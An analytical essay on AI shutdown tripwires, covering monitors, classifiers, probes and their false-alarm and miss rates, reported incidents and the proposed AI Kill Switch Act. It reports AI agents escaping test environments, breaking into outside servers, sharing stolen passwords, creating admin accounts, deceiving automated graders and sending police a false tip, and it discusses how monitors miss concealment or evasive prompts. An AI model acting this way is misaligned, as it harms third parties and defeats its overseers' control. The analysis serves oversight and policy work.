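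Developers can also act whenever they can't rule out the danger, so that uncertainty leads to more protection, much as a reactor's control rods drop when the power fails. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was, and Anthropic had already taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. In the example with 50 tasks, developers would compare the threshold with the upper bound of 64 percent instead of the score of 40, and the model would count as having crossed it.

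This works as long as the required action causes fairly little disruption. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1 still block some harmless requests, which annoys users but leaves the model running. If the action were a shutdown, errors as large as these would stop nearly every leading model. Developers already apply the principle less strictly at higher thresholds. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for new weapons. It released Fable 5.1, which is the same model with more safeguards, using the biological protections from the previous version.

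## Signals from a running system as trip variables

A developer who releases a model on an uncertain test result has another chance to catch the danger while the model is running. The readings available then differ mainly in how much someone must infer from them. A log entry showing a connection to a forbidden address is close to the harm itself. Judging danger from a piece of text, a model's working notes or the numbers inside the model takes more inference.

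### Boundary events

A boundary event is an action that breaks a limit set for the system in advance, such as connecting to an address outside the permitted list or using a credential (a password or access key) that nobody issued to the agent. The sensors are ordinary logs. A network gateway records each connection, a login service records each credential, and a simple program checks the entries against a list, so nobody has to interpret text or guess the model's goals.

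In the misconfigured test described earlier, a model triggered a security alert at AISI when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testing infrastructure. Decoys can provide even clearer signals. A typical decoy is a password that opens nothing and that no legitimate task requires, so false alarms should be rare. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its models left their test environment, lists "deception-based tripwires" among the company's new safeguards.

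A boundary event can reveal only violations of rules built into the boundary. IT Brief UK describes another OpenAI model that was supposed to report its results only in Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed a benchmark's public instructions and posted the results on the open internet. If the network permits that connection, the log shows nothing unusual.

Many boundary events also have ordinary explanations, such as a badly configured program, so security teams usually look for several related events before they act. The closest measured result comes from ordinary computer networks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a system in which fixed rules flag suspicious events, a second step links related events into one case, and Google's Gemini 4 reviews the case. In three test environments, the system found 61 percent of attacks on average,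 with 5.8 false alarms a day. A stricter setup cut false alarms to 3.1 a day but found only 43 percent of attacks. A security team can investigate six false alarms a day, but a trip that disconnected a company's network that often would be unacceptable.

### Classifiers that score text

A misuse classifier is a model that scores text for signs of a forbidden purpose, and the developer chooses the score at which the system refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores each response together with the user's question while Claude is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway through.

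Running a large classifier on every conversation would take a lot of compute, so a first stage that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a second stage, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the first stage's score plus 0.45 times the second's. Anthropic can set the first stage's threshold low because it is used for screening.

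Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries, compared with 0.38 percent for the version Anthropic had published a year earlier. Nearly all queries are harmless, so 0.05 percent is roughly the false alarm rate.

The detection rate is harder to estimate. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Only one attack got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got all eight. This result can't be read as a miss rate of one in 198,000, because it counts only attacks that work on most of the questions and leaves out those that got just one harmful answer. The miss rate also depends on who is attacking. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme broke an earlier two-stage version completely,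 with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A reasoning monitor is usually a second model that reads this text, along with the actions that follow, and looks for signs of deception, data theft or sabotage. It can give earlier warning than a boundary log, since a plan to break into a server may appear in the reasoning well before the attempt. But unlike a boundary log, it relies on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions.

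OpenAI found some support for this assumption when it reviewed the July incident. Its models had tried to deceive the automated graders of their tasks, and their reasoning was very explicit about it. The company has since extended reasoning monitors to training and evaluation. It reports that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

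This is the most relevant 2026 result for a trip, but it includes no detection rate or false alarm rate. The developers tested the monitor on one incident that they already knew about. Even if the incident had been chosen at random, one success in one trial would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5 percent. The number of harmless experiments the monitor would have interrupted that month is also unknown.

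A monitor's error rates can be estimated. AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then counted how many cases it missed among those that people had identified by hand. This miss rate applies to cheating that people can recognise. It is weak evidence of how much the monitor would miss in models that write less down or that reason about whether they are in a test, as Mythos 5.2 often does.

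### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token as it works. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

With activations of 2, −1 and 3, weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.4 and an offset *b* of −0.5, the score is 0.7, which exceeds a setpoint of 0.5. Real probes use thousands of activations per token, and developers find the weights by training on prompts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

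In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The design they selected computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table gives its results on prompts that differed from those in training.

| Kind of prompt | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
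|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary coding | 0.7% | n/a |
| Short, about security | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Conversation over several turns, about security | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Very long | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The probe flags harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. The hazard again depends on context, because a defender and an attacker can type nearly the same words. The probe's miss rate rose to 42 percent on prompts designed to evade detection.

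Such errors depend on the subject as well as the instrument, and few people have a harmless reason to ask for detailed weapons instructions. Anthropic's best stand-alone probe, which looks for weapons questions, let about 1.4 percent of some 7,000 recorded attacks succeed at a setting that refused 0.1 percent of ordinary chats. The two test sets are too different to compare directly.

Kramár and colleagues chose as their setpoint the threshold that minimised a weighted error, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging harmless security questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. A reactor engineer starts from an analytical limit and has to accept the spurious trips that result. Kramár and colleagues had no such limit, so the weight they gave false alarms determined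 how many attacks got through.

One of the other probes missed only 2.7 percent of attacks spread over several turns, but it also flagged 70 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations.

### The base rate

Suppose a public AI service handles 100 million sessions a day, where a session is one conversation or one agent task, and 10 of them are dangerous. A detector catches 90 percent of dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it produces

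10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 11,000 is true. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the target event is, and Stefan Axelsson discussed it for intrusion detection in 2000. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly help, because there would be 10 true alarms instead of 9 and still 100,000 false ones.

If every alarm shut down the whole service, the first false shutdown would come, on average, less than a second after the start. To have only one false shutdown a year, the operator would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 36.5 billion. That is roughly 37 million times lower than the detector's 0.1 percent and 18 million times lower than the 0.05 percent that Anthropic measured.

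Reactors reduce spurious trips by voting. Suppose several such detectors must all raise an alarm about the same session, and their errors are independent.

| Detectors that must agree | Average time between false shutdowns | Dangerous sessions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 seconds | 90% |
| 2 | 14 minutes | 81% |
| 3 | 10 days | 73% |
| 4 | 27 years | 66% |

Four detectors would be enough if their errors were independent, though they would miss a third of the dangerous sessions. But they all read the same conversation, so a toxicologist's question about nerve agents may trigger all of them. If only 1 percent of a detector's false alarms have causes that also trigger all the others, there will be about 1,000 false shutdowns a day, however many detectors are used. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate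 classifiers' scores were with each other. A probe and a classifier are therefore a better pair, but they are still not independent.

An operator would also have trouble showing that the false alarm rate was low enough. By the same reasoning that requires 59 good readings in the reactor case, 95 percent confidence would take about 110 billion harmless sessions without a false alarm. That is the service's entire traffic for three years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

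Dangerous sessions can be even rarer than in this example. After finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. One flagged transcript in 2.3 million was therefore a serious incident, which is a reasonable yield when a flag leads only to further review.

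The detector from the example can be a good trip for a risky laboratory test even though, with the same setpoint, it would not work for a public service. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. On those 43 runs, the detector would have raised about eight true alarms and, on average, 0.03 false ones. Because almost every alarm would have been correct, it would have been sensible to stop the whole test at the first one.

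### Stopping one session instead of the service

Most of the difficulty disappears if an alarm stops only the session that caused it. The detector still catches 9 of the 10 dangerous sessions a day, and the 100,000 false alarms interrupt one harmless session in a thousand. Someone with one session a day would have one interrupted about every three years.

However, some users would be interrupted more often than others. If a security professional asked one question a day and the false alarm rate were the 6.7 percent in the table of probe results, a false alarm would end a session about every two weeks. Checking 100,000 alarms a day before stopping any sessions would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers at five minutes per alarm, so the stop has to be automatic.

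Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, used in the company's own tests, that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This system has all the parts of an industrial trip, including a final element that acts before harm occurs.

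A false alarm in one session is tolerable, but people are still tempted to suppress it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that measures to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in collections of intrusion-detection rules. An instrument engineer would call this drift towards a less sensitive setpoint.

Ending a session is enough only if the danger does not persist outside it. In the OpenAI incident, agents in separate test runs left one another notes in a shared software store, including passwords they had found. If one run had been stopped, later runs could still have read the notes. To clean up, OpenAI had to disable 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It is now developing tools to halt all runs of a given model, agent or task at once without shutting everything down.

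An operator could also shut down the whole service when the number of alarms passes a setpoint. The detector in the example raises about 4,170 false alarms an hour, with a standard deviation of about 65 if they are independent. A setpoint roughly 240 above the average would cause about one spurious shutdown a year. But it would take about 265 dangerous sessions in an hour to add 240 alarms, which is more than 600 times the usual rate. Real traffic also varies with the time of day and the news, so the margin would have to be larger. Such a trip could catch a new model version that misbehaves on a large scale, but it would not detect a single session in which someone designs a weapon.

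### Two incidents against the clock

Even a correct signal is useless for a trip if it arrives too late. The detailed timeline in OpenAI's report lets readers compare detection time with time to harm.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere.

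| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a search for open network services, inside OpenAI's research systems |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the shared software store and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face, then run commands on its servers |
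| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and stops the evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The agents reached the internet a little over three days before the first data leaked from Hugging Face and eleven days before the alert that led to the shutdown. In the last stage, they had administrator access to several groups of servers within 13 hours of first running a command in Hugging Face's production systems.

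Yet a boundary signal had come two weeks before the break-in. Staff investigated the port sweep on 27 June and correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run, in which agents were using the software store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In industrial terms, the sensor worked but was connected to an alarm instead of a trip. Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents later used a different vulnerability, but it would at least have forced someone to decide whether to restart.

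OpenAI has changed the logic since then. Its reasoning monitor aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the teams it calls cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty now leads to a stop. The company is also working on automatic termination for cases where nobody responds. An hour from signal to pause would have fitted easily into the day or more of warning that OpenAI calculates. (A bill on AI shutdowns followed the incident.)

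Anthropic's case from the same month left no such room. On 18 July the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that one page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and that the model filled in a form there stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The harm was limited and occurred when the model submitted the form.

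Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*). It notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. It was therefore stopped by a spam filter or a clerk in Philadelphia rather than by any safeguard at Anthropic.

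Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of action. Another is exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. Detecting the police tip within a minute instead of 81 days would still not have stopped it. The state just before the click is well inside the trip set, so only a check that held the form back could have worked. That check would also have needed a rule to distinguish a police website from the many pages where filling in a form is harmless.

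Other incidents fall between these two. In one Claude test, according to Fortune (2026), 15 real systems installed a software package that was online for about an hour. In another, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. A count of outside connections would have given thousands of readings before any harm. But Anthropic believed the tests had no internet access, and it found the incidents only by searching old transcripts. One incident from January 2026 did not come to light until August because the first search had left out the transcripts that contained it.

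### Tripwires and the safety valve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed using such signals to stop an AI system, a method he called tripwires, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Conitzer summarises the approach as developers monitoring the system for dangerous "thoughts" or actions. Boundary logs cover the actions, and reasoning monitors and probes are attempts to cover the thoughts. Conitzer points out that developers may watch for the wrong signs or be unable to detect the right ones, and that both problems are worse if the system is trying to stay hidden.

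His own proposal, the shutdown safety valve introduced earlier, is a tripwire that the system has reason to trigger, because its primary goal is to be shut down. The developer builds a second enclosure, as strong as possible, around the deliberately weak one and the off-switch just outside it. The developer can then arrange for worrying abilities to open the inner enclosure, for example by setting up a public website where a single visit opens it and telling the system about the site. A system that gains free access to the internet, or that can talk a person into visiting a page, can then shut itself down at once. Similarly, the inner enclosure could open when the system solves puzzles about what other people believe, as a test of its ability to manipulate.

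Conitzer states what would have to be true for this to work. He describes an AI system by a list of its abilities. For every dangerous list *c*, there must be a list *a*, lower in every ability, such that:

1. Any system with at least the abilities in *a* can break out of the inner enclosure.
2. Developers will at some point test a system with abilities between *a* and *c*, and finish testing it before they try anything stronger.
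3. That system will immediately break out and press the button.
4. Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

If all four premises hold, nobody builds a dangerous system. Anyone about to reach *c* would already have tested a weaker system that shut itself down, and would have stopped there. Suppose there is only one ability, and a system can escape at level 50 and is dangerous at level 80. Developers who go from 40 to 60 get a warning before they reach 85, but those who go straight from 40 to 85 get none.

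Conitzer considers these assumptions strong and offers the argument mainly to show where the idea could fail. A system that wants to be off might also go too far to make sure it stays off, by changing the world so that nobody can restart it or by creating other AI systems to prevent a restart. It might complete its useful task first because it was earlier told to finish everything, or help similar systems shut down, expecting them to do the same for it.

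He also worries that a powerful system might stay inside its enclosure for years, until people depend on it, and then find the way out and switch itself off. The escape routes should therefore be ones that a system finds either immediately or never. Another objection is that the system may waste time on escape attempts, but he expects that developers can make it give up after a short while.

The valve's one clear advantage over a monitor is that the system itself provides the signal, so nobody has to pick ten dangerous sessions out of 100 million. But the valve depends entirely on the third premise, which concerns a goal that no instrument can confirm.

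The fourth premise depends on people, and what happened at OpenAI in July gives some idea of how well it might hold. OpenAI's models had no goal of being shut down, but they broke out of an enclosure, and the company found out on 5 July. It fixed the weakness they had used and restarted the evaluations two days later. By 8 July the agents were on the internet.

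## How off-switch laws define the condition for shutdown

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a "covered incident". The definition of a covered incident therefore serves as a trip condition.

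The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January and wants the bill to pass before this Congress ends. Otherwise it lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Who needs a switch

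The bill applies to a company that operates a "covered technology", offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. These thresholds determine who must have a switch, but not when anyone uses it. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects them to cover the developers of leading models and the first companies that build systems on those models, but not ordinary business customers.

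A limit set in dollars allows more operations as computing gets cheaper. Suppose an A100 chip running at 40 percent of full speed rents for $1 an hour. It performs 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so $100 million buys 4.5 × 10²⁵, which is between the EU's threshold and California's. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the same money buys 1.8 × 10²⁶ after four years. If better algorithms also keep having the effect of doubling compute every nine months, a system just below the limit in four years would be as capable as one that takes 7 × 10²⁷ operations today, about 160 times what $100 million buys now.

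H.R. 9917 also leaves open which day's price counts. It refers only to the "prevailing" price, which the Secretary determines. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the price at the start of training. If "prevailing" means current, a system could stop being covered while it is running. For example, the computing for a system that took 120 million chip-hours would be worth $120 million at $1 an hour, which is over the limit, but if the price fell by a quarter, it would be worth $90 million, which is under it.

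The revenue test also has a gap. Read literally, it requires the $500 million to have come from the particular system in the previous year, which is impossible for a new system. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July break-in, on 9 July 2026, so it can't have earned anything from it in 2025. If a developer replaces its leading model every few months, the law might never cover its newest one. The Secretary could avoid this by counting the revenue from all of a company's large systems together.

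The bill lets the Secretary correct such problems. Within 90 days of enactment and every year after, the department must update its definitions of covered companies and covered technology. It has to consider the burden on small firms, what the systems can do and how developers distribute the weights, among other things. The department could therefore change the dollar figure or add a capability test. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, recommends periodic reviews of this kind if the responsible agency has the information and expertise to do them. But the yearly update doesn't extend to the definition of a covered incident, so the trip condition would stay as Congress wrote it even if the department adjusted the screening threshold.

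### Four kinds of covered incident

Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction is the easiest trigger to observe, because a log can show that someone gave the instruction and that the system was still running afterwards. However, this trigger applies only after somebody has decided to shut the system down, and the bill does not specify the grounds for that decision. The bill also sets no minimum severity. An agent that completes one more step after a user tells it to stop might count, and this would happen constantly on a service with 100 million sessions a day.

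The remedy is also awkward, because when a system blocks a shutdown, the response is another order to shut it down. An engineer would connect this signal to a separate final element that the system can't influence, such as a breaker in the power supply.

The threshold of at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct is clear, but it is reached only after the harm has happened. A trip set at this threshold could still prevent a repetition. For example, the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second fatal crash, protected later passengers.

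Even counting the damage may take a long time. Damage from corrupted bank records, for instance, could build up over months, and someone would have to show that the AI system caused it. Bhargava, discussing liability, says causation is very complicated to prove because the model, the data and the company's own controls all interact.

The concealment trigger applies when a system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism. Officials would learn only about systems that hide things badly, because successful concealment goes unseen. Researchers can look for concealment by comparing a model's behaviour under different conditions, but the bill excludes incidents that occur in this kind of structured testing. A loose reading would also make the trigger far too sensitive. Models often omit from their written reasoning something that affected the answer, and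 if every such omission counts as concealment, most deployed models have already met the condition.

The remaining trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An unintended goal is a hidden hazard, but the bill gives four examples that are easier to observe. The system might act against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change safety restrictions without authorisation, subvert a monitor or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

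Unauthorised access to weights would make a good trip condition because the weights are in known files, a storage server can log every request for them, and a check can run before a file opens. But the bill lists such access only as an example of pursuing an unintended goal, so access alone may not count as an incident. If a wrong setting let an agent open the weights during a routine backup, officials would still have to decide what goal the agent was pursuing. They would not have to make that decision if a clause made any unauthorised access an incident, whatever the reason.

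| Requirement | Interference with shutdown | Deaths or damage | Concealment | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A variable readable in operation | Passes | Passes for deaths; damage takes longer | Fails if the concealment works | Fails for the goal; passes for access to weights |
| A validated link to harm | Partly: faults can also delay a shutdown | Passes: it is the harm | Fails | Partly, for the listed examples |
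| A known bound on error | Can pass, with regular drills | Partly: causation is open to dispute | Fails | Fails for the goal |
| Enough time to act | Only if the first instruction came early | Fails for the first victims | Unknown | Can pass if a check blocks the access |
| A shutdown that removes the hazard | Needs a second, independent switch | Stops further harm from the hosted system | Leaves the weights | Leaves the weights and any copies |

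A shutdown order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong, but keeping the weights also preserves the model's capability.

### From the incident to the order

Covered incidents are the permitted reasons for a manual shutdown, and none would shut a system down automatically. The Secretary must determine that one has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and may then order action proportionate to it. Bhargava points out that the government decides when to use the switch.

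The Secretary may also learn of an incident late, because companies have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Under a 15-day rule, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it, 24 days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data.

A mistaken order would take effect at once and be slow to undo. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while the Secretary takes up to five days to decide. On a service with 100 million sessions a day, that amounts to half a billion sessions. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused, and the company can go to court. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

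The bill also provides for earlier, milder measures. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. Companies might slow the system down, disable one capability or go back to an earlier version. Going back to an earlier version could be reasonably equivalent to a plant's safe state, because customers who depend on the system could keep working. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

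But "credible risk" has no numerical threshold, and these provisions concern what companies must be able to do. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says it empowers the government to act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but the text doesn't go that far unless the Secretary interprets "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly.

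### The exclusion of tests

All four triggers exclude what happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, for example by telling a model to resist shutdown, so a law that counted every success as an incident would punish the most thorough testers.

However, the break-in at Hugging Face also began in a structured test. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, objects that the bill leaves out the incidents that prompted it. Officials could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that agents loose on the internet have left that environment. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI hadn't released the model mainly responsible.

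In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office names a second episode the bill is meant to address. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

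Weak safeguards are not a covered incident under H.R. 9917 either. A user can get a model to find security flaws without a blocked shutdown, ten deaths, concealment or a goal of the model's own. The bill would therefore probably not have allowed a shutdown order in either of the cases its sponsors cite.

A narrower exclusion, covering only what stays inside the test environment, would fix part of this. Any unauthorised action that reached an outside computer would still count. Network logs can show whether an action left the test environment, and testers could still provoke a model as much as they liked.

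### Definitions in other laws

Most AI laws require a report after an incident instead of a shutdown. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to MultiState. The two laws differ more in how they define an incident than in their deadlines.

| Law | The condition | What follows |
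|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Theft of weights or loss of control that injures or kills; harm on a catastrophic scale; deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | A report |
| RAISE Act, New York, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Critical harm; or an event such as a model acting unasked or its weights escaping, if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | A report |
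| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | A report |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The judgement of whoever oversees a high-risk system | A stop |
| SB 1047, California, vetoed | Conditions that the developer sets out in advance | A full shutdown |

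LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* criticises SB 53 for having thresholds that are too high or too uncertain. Three of the law's four incident categories require physical harm or a catastrophe, which is defined as 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers deception and requires the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. So a developer often wouldn't have to report that an agent had escaped and attacked another company, or that a foreign state had stolen unreleased weights.

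LawAI would make such events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm. It prefers observable categories because a developer can't confidently apply a test of "materially increased" risk. It would also let California's emergency agency add new categories by regulation, a power that H.R. 9917 doesn't give the federal government.

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the European definition and calls many of its terms vague. The definition has already produced inconsistent results. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so the text alone might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI reported the break-in. But it didn't report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users'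 credentials. LawAI suspects this was at least partly because the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain. OpenAI may therefore have applied the same definition in two different ways, which a trip condition should not allow.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must halt in a safe state, as industrial standards also require, but the Act lets the overseer decide when to stop it.

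According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's national emergency plan of that year includes AI among the risks that authorities should watch. Its older cybersecurity plan grades incidents into four levels of severity and uses four colours to warn of possible incidents. The grades depend on harm, as does the ten-death condition in H.R. 9917, but the warnings allow officials to respond earlier. To apply the warnings to AI, someone would still have to decide which readings justify each colour.

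California's SB 53 does not require a kill switch, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom revived the idea two years after vetoing it. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), of 18 September, asked for recommendations on a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify, and on a definition of incidents that includes loss of control. The recommendations, which followed in November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

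### A number in the law or a duty to derive one

Unlike H.R. 9917, SB 1047 would have set the goal of avoiding critical harm and left each developer to work out its own trip conditions. It required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to describe in detail, in their safety protocols, when they would do so.

Nuclear and process-safety rules mostly work this way. No regulation sets Beaver Valley's 109 percent trip point, and the operator has to justify it to the NRC. Under IEC 61511, a chemical plant's operator must specify each trip before building it. The specification includes the safe state, the measurement and its trip point, the response time and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips.

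These rules give numbers for the result the operator must achieve, not for the reading that should trigger a shutdown. After a loss of coolant, for instance, the NRC allows the metal tubes around the fuel to reach a calculated temperature of at most 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). IEC 61511 has reliability bands, one of which allows a trip to fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. These limits depend partly on how much risk the public should have to accept. The trigger reading depends on the plant, which the operator knows best.

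An AI law could do the same for boundary events. It could require a company to show, with 95 percent confidence, that when an agent connects to an address outside its permitted list, the company stops it within one minute in at least 95 percent of cases. The company would choose the sensors and the setpoint. It could show compliance by staging 59 such connections and stopping the agent within a minute each time, and a regulator could repeat the test. The staged connections would have to resemble real ones, and the experiments with North Sea gas detectors were weak in this respect.

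The two big advantages of this approach are that a developer can revise its setpoint when it changes a model, without waiting for Congress, and that it has to explain why the setpoint works. The weakness is that the approach relies on developers being able to derive a setpoint. If the law's goal were "no catastrophic loss of control", they would have no error bounds to calculate one from, and could justify their choice only with a written argument. They would also have a commercial reason to conclude that a convenient setpoint was safe.

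The regulator would need enough experts to check the arguments quickly. Nuclear regulators can spend years on one design, but Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026.

A fixed number in the law is much easier to enforce. It is the same for all companies, a small agency can apply it, and a developer can't use a clever analysis to argue that it doesn't apply. It can also be useful when nobody knows how to derive the right value. But lawmakers tend to choose quantities that are easy to count, such as dollars, operations and deaths, which either measure danger poorly or reveal it too late. The number may also become outdated, as the $100 million limit would if computing kept getting cheaper.

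The two approaches can be combined. The law could set a cautious default for everyone and allow a developer to use a different setpoint if it proves to the regulator that this is at least as safe. This would work for permitted connections or access to weights, but not for hidden goals, because lawmakers would have neither a sensible default nor a way for developers to justify a different setpoint.

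### Broad wording and unforeseen dangers

A defender of H.R. 9917 might reply that its wording is broad on purpose, because nobody can list all the dangers in advance. Before July 2026, few lawmakers would have thought to write a clause about agents that pass one another stolen passwords through a shared software store. A phrase like "loss-of-control scenario" can cover events that lawmakers didn't foresee, which a list of exact conditions can't do.

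That is a strong argument for giving officials some discretion. LawAI accepts a version of it for incident reports. Besides its observable categories, it wants developers to report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety. This catch-all does little harm, because an unnecessary report only takes up somebody's time. Shutting down a leading model unnecessarily would interrupt millions of people, including those who rely on it in hospitals and power companies. Foreign customers might also avoid American AI agents if the US government could order them off, a concern raised in the CyberScoop piece. A broad power to shut systems down therefore needs stronger checks than a broad duty to report, but H.R. 9917 lets a shutdown order take effect before anyone reviews it.

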